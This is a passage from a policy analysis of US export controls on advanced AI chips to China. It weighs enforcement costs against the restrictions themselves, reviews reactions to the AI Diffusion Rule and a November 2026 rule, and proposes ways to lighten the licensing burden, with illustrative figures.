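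Harithas takes a middle position in his CSIS commentary, judging export controls by whether they stop China from making advanced chips at scale. By that standard, machines, spare parts and design software matter more than finished chips. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, similarly argues that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership, and that the United States should also invest in innovation.

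His emphasis on equipment also addresses part of the industry's warning. Chinese chips can replace American ones only if Chinese factories can make enough of them, so effective controls on equipment make it less risky to restrict chips. If the equipment controls fail, Chinese producers will be able to supply the customers that the chip restrictions create for them.

But a short-lived advantage in chips can still be worth having if AI is developing quickly. Harithas still recommends certified sellers and approved shippers in the same commentary, though his low expectations are a reason to keep those schemes cheap.

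### Whether to restrict and how to enforce

Much of this dispute is about whether China should have the chips at all, which is a different question from how to enforce a restriction. If BIS could identify every real buyer instantly and for free, NVIDIA would still lose a sale to a company in Shanghai if policy forbade it, so that loss comes from the restriction itself. But a Canadian university would no longer wait 76 days for its licence, because enforcement causes that delay.

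By this test, most of the business council's complaints about sales in China are arguments for a different policy, not evidence that certified sellers or digital waybills would be a mistake. CNAS's estimates show that enforcement has been weak, but they cannot show how much China should be allowed to buy. In January 2026, BIS began to consider H200 sales to China case by case. This changed the restriction but left open how to keep chips from the buyers BIS would still refuse.

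If a restriction is very expensive to enforce, that is a reason to narrow it. A government that allows more chip sales to China, as under ITIF's plan, can also spend less on policing them. But a government that has already decided to keep the best chips from China still has to choose an enforcement method, and it should weigh the burden of each method against the number of chips it stops.

### Reactions to the two broad rules

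The AI Diffusion Rule provoked the most opposition, and BIS withdrew it before it could block any sales. The rule's economic effects are therefore largely untested, but the episode is good evidence that a control covering most of the world may be withdrawn before it can work.

Industry opposition varied. In *AI Export Controls Need A Touch-Up, Not An Overhaul*, Hoefer (2025) called the rule imperfect but thought it tried to strike a careful balance. He was more worried that the new administration would put dozens of AI firms, many without clear military ties, on the Entity List and so discourage research and business partnerships. He preferred risk tiers and licensing agreements vetted in advance. Some companies may thus prefer a predictable preventive control to a blacklist that can grow without warning.

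The November 2026 rule is narrower. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed it as an important step against "dangerous export control loopholes" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). Foreign reactions were more anxious. Singapore's ministries said they were asking affected companies how the rule might hurt their business (Xinhua, *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls*, 2026), and the government defended the country as a "trusted international business hub" (Ang, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*, 2026). 이 reports that the changes for foundries could also affect Samsung's contract chipmaking business.

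Morrison Foerster suggests that companies use the comment period to address the computing threshold for data centres and how BIS adds linked sites together. Data-centre operators may otherwise have to separate the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest. By early December the rule had been in force for only about two weeks, too short to show whether buyers outside China will switch to Chinese chips.

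### Making the burden smaller

BIS could exempt small orders from licensing. Suppose buyers place 10,000 orders a year, of which 8,000 average 16 chips and 2,000 average 1,000 chips. If BIS requires licences only for the larger orders, it reads 80 percent fewer applications and still reviews 94 percent of the chips. However, the exempt orders contain 128,000 chips, which is close to CNAS's median estimate of the number smuggled in 2024. An exemption would therefore need yearly limits and reporting to guard against shell companies.

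BIS could also concentrate its checks on risky routes. In an example with invented numbers, 20 of 10,000 sales are diversions of 500 chips each, and the riskiest tenth of sales contains 16 of those diversions. Each check costs an honest buyer $5,000, and checks stop half of the diversions they cover.

| | Check every sale | Check the riskiest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Honest buyers checked | 9,980 | 984 |
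| Cost to honest buyers | $49.9 million | $4.9 million |
| Chips stopped | 5,000 | 4,000 |
| Cost per chip stopped | $9,980 | $1,230 |

Checking only the riskiest tenth of sales stops four fifths as many chips as checking every sale, at a tenth of the cost. But smugglers will switch routes once they know which ones BIS watches. If half of the 16 diversions shift to other routes, the targeted check stops only 2,000 chips. BIS would need to update its list of routes as smugglers move, and check some of the other sales at random to find their new routes.

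Faster treatment for trusted countries and companies would free staff for difficult cases. After BIS eased defence-related licensing for Australia and the United Kingdom in 2024, applications for the two countries fell by about half in early 2025, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing Impact of Reduced Licensing Requirements for Australia, UK, Official Says* (2025). Average waits across all countries did not fall that year, so BIS would also have to use the time it saves to review other applications.

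The validated end-user programme for data centres offers individual buyers a similar saving, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded* explains. The experience of Samsung and SK Hynix suggests that BIS should also state in advance what would make a buyer lose its status. BIS could then quickly suspend new shipments to a suspect buyer while letting honest buyers plan several years ahead.

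Some improvements to licensing would not weaken any check. CSIS recommends that career staff decide routine cases, that applicants receive automatic updates, and that an outside body monitor whether BIS meets its deadlines. BIS could also publish how long undecided applications have been waiting, alongside the average wait for finished ones. Before ordering servers, a Malaysian start-up would then know whether to plan for a wait of two months or five.
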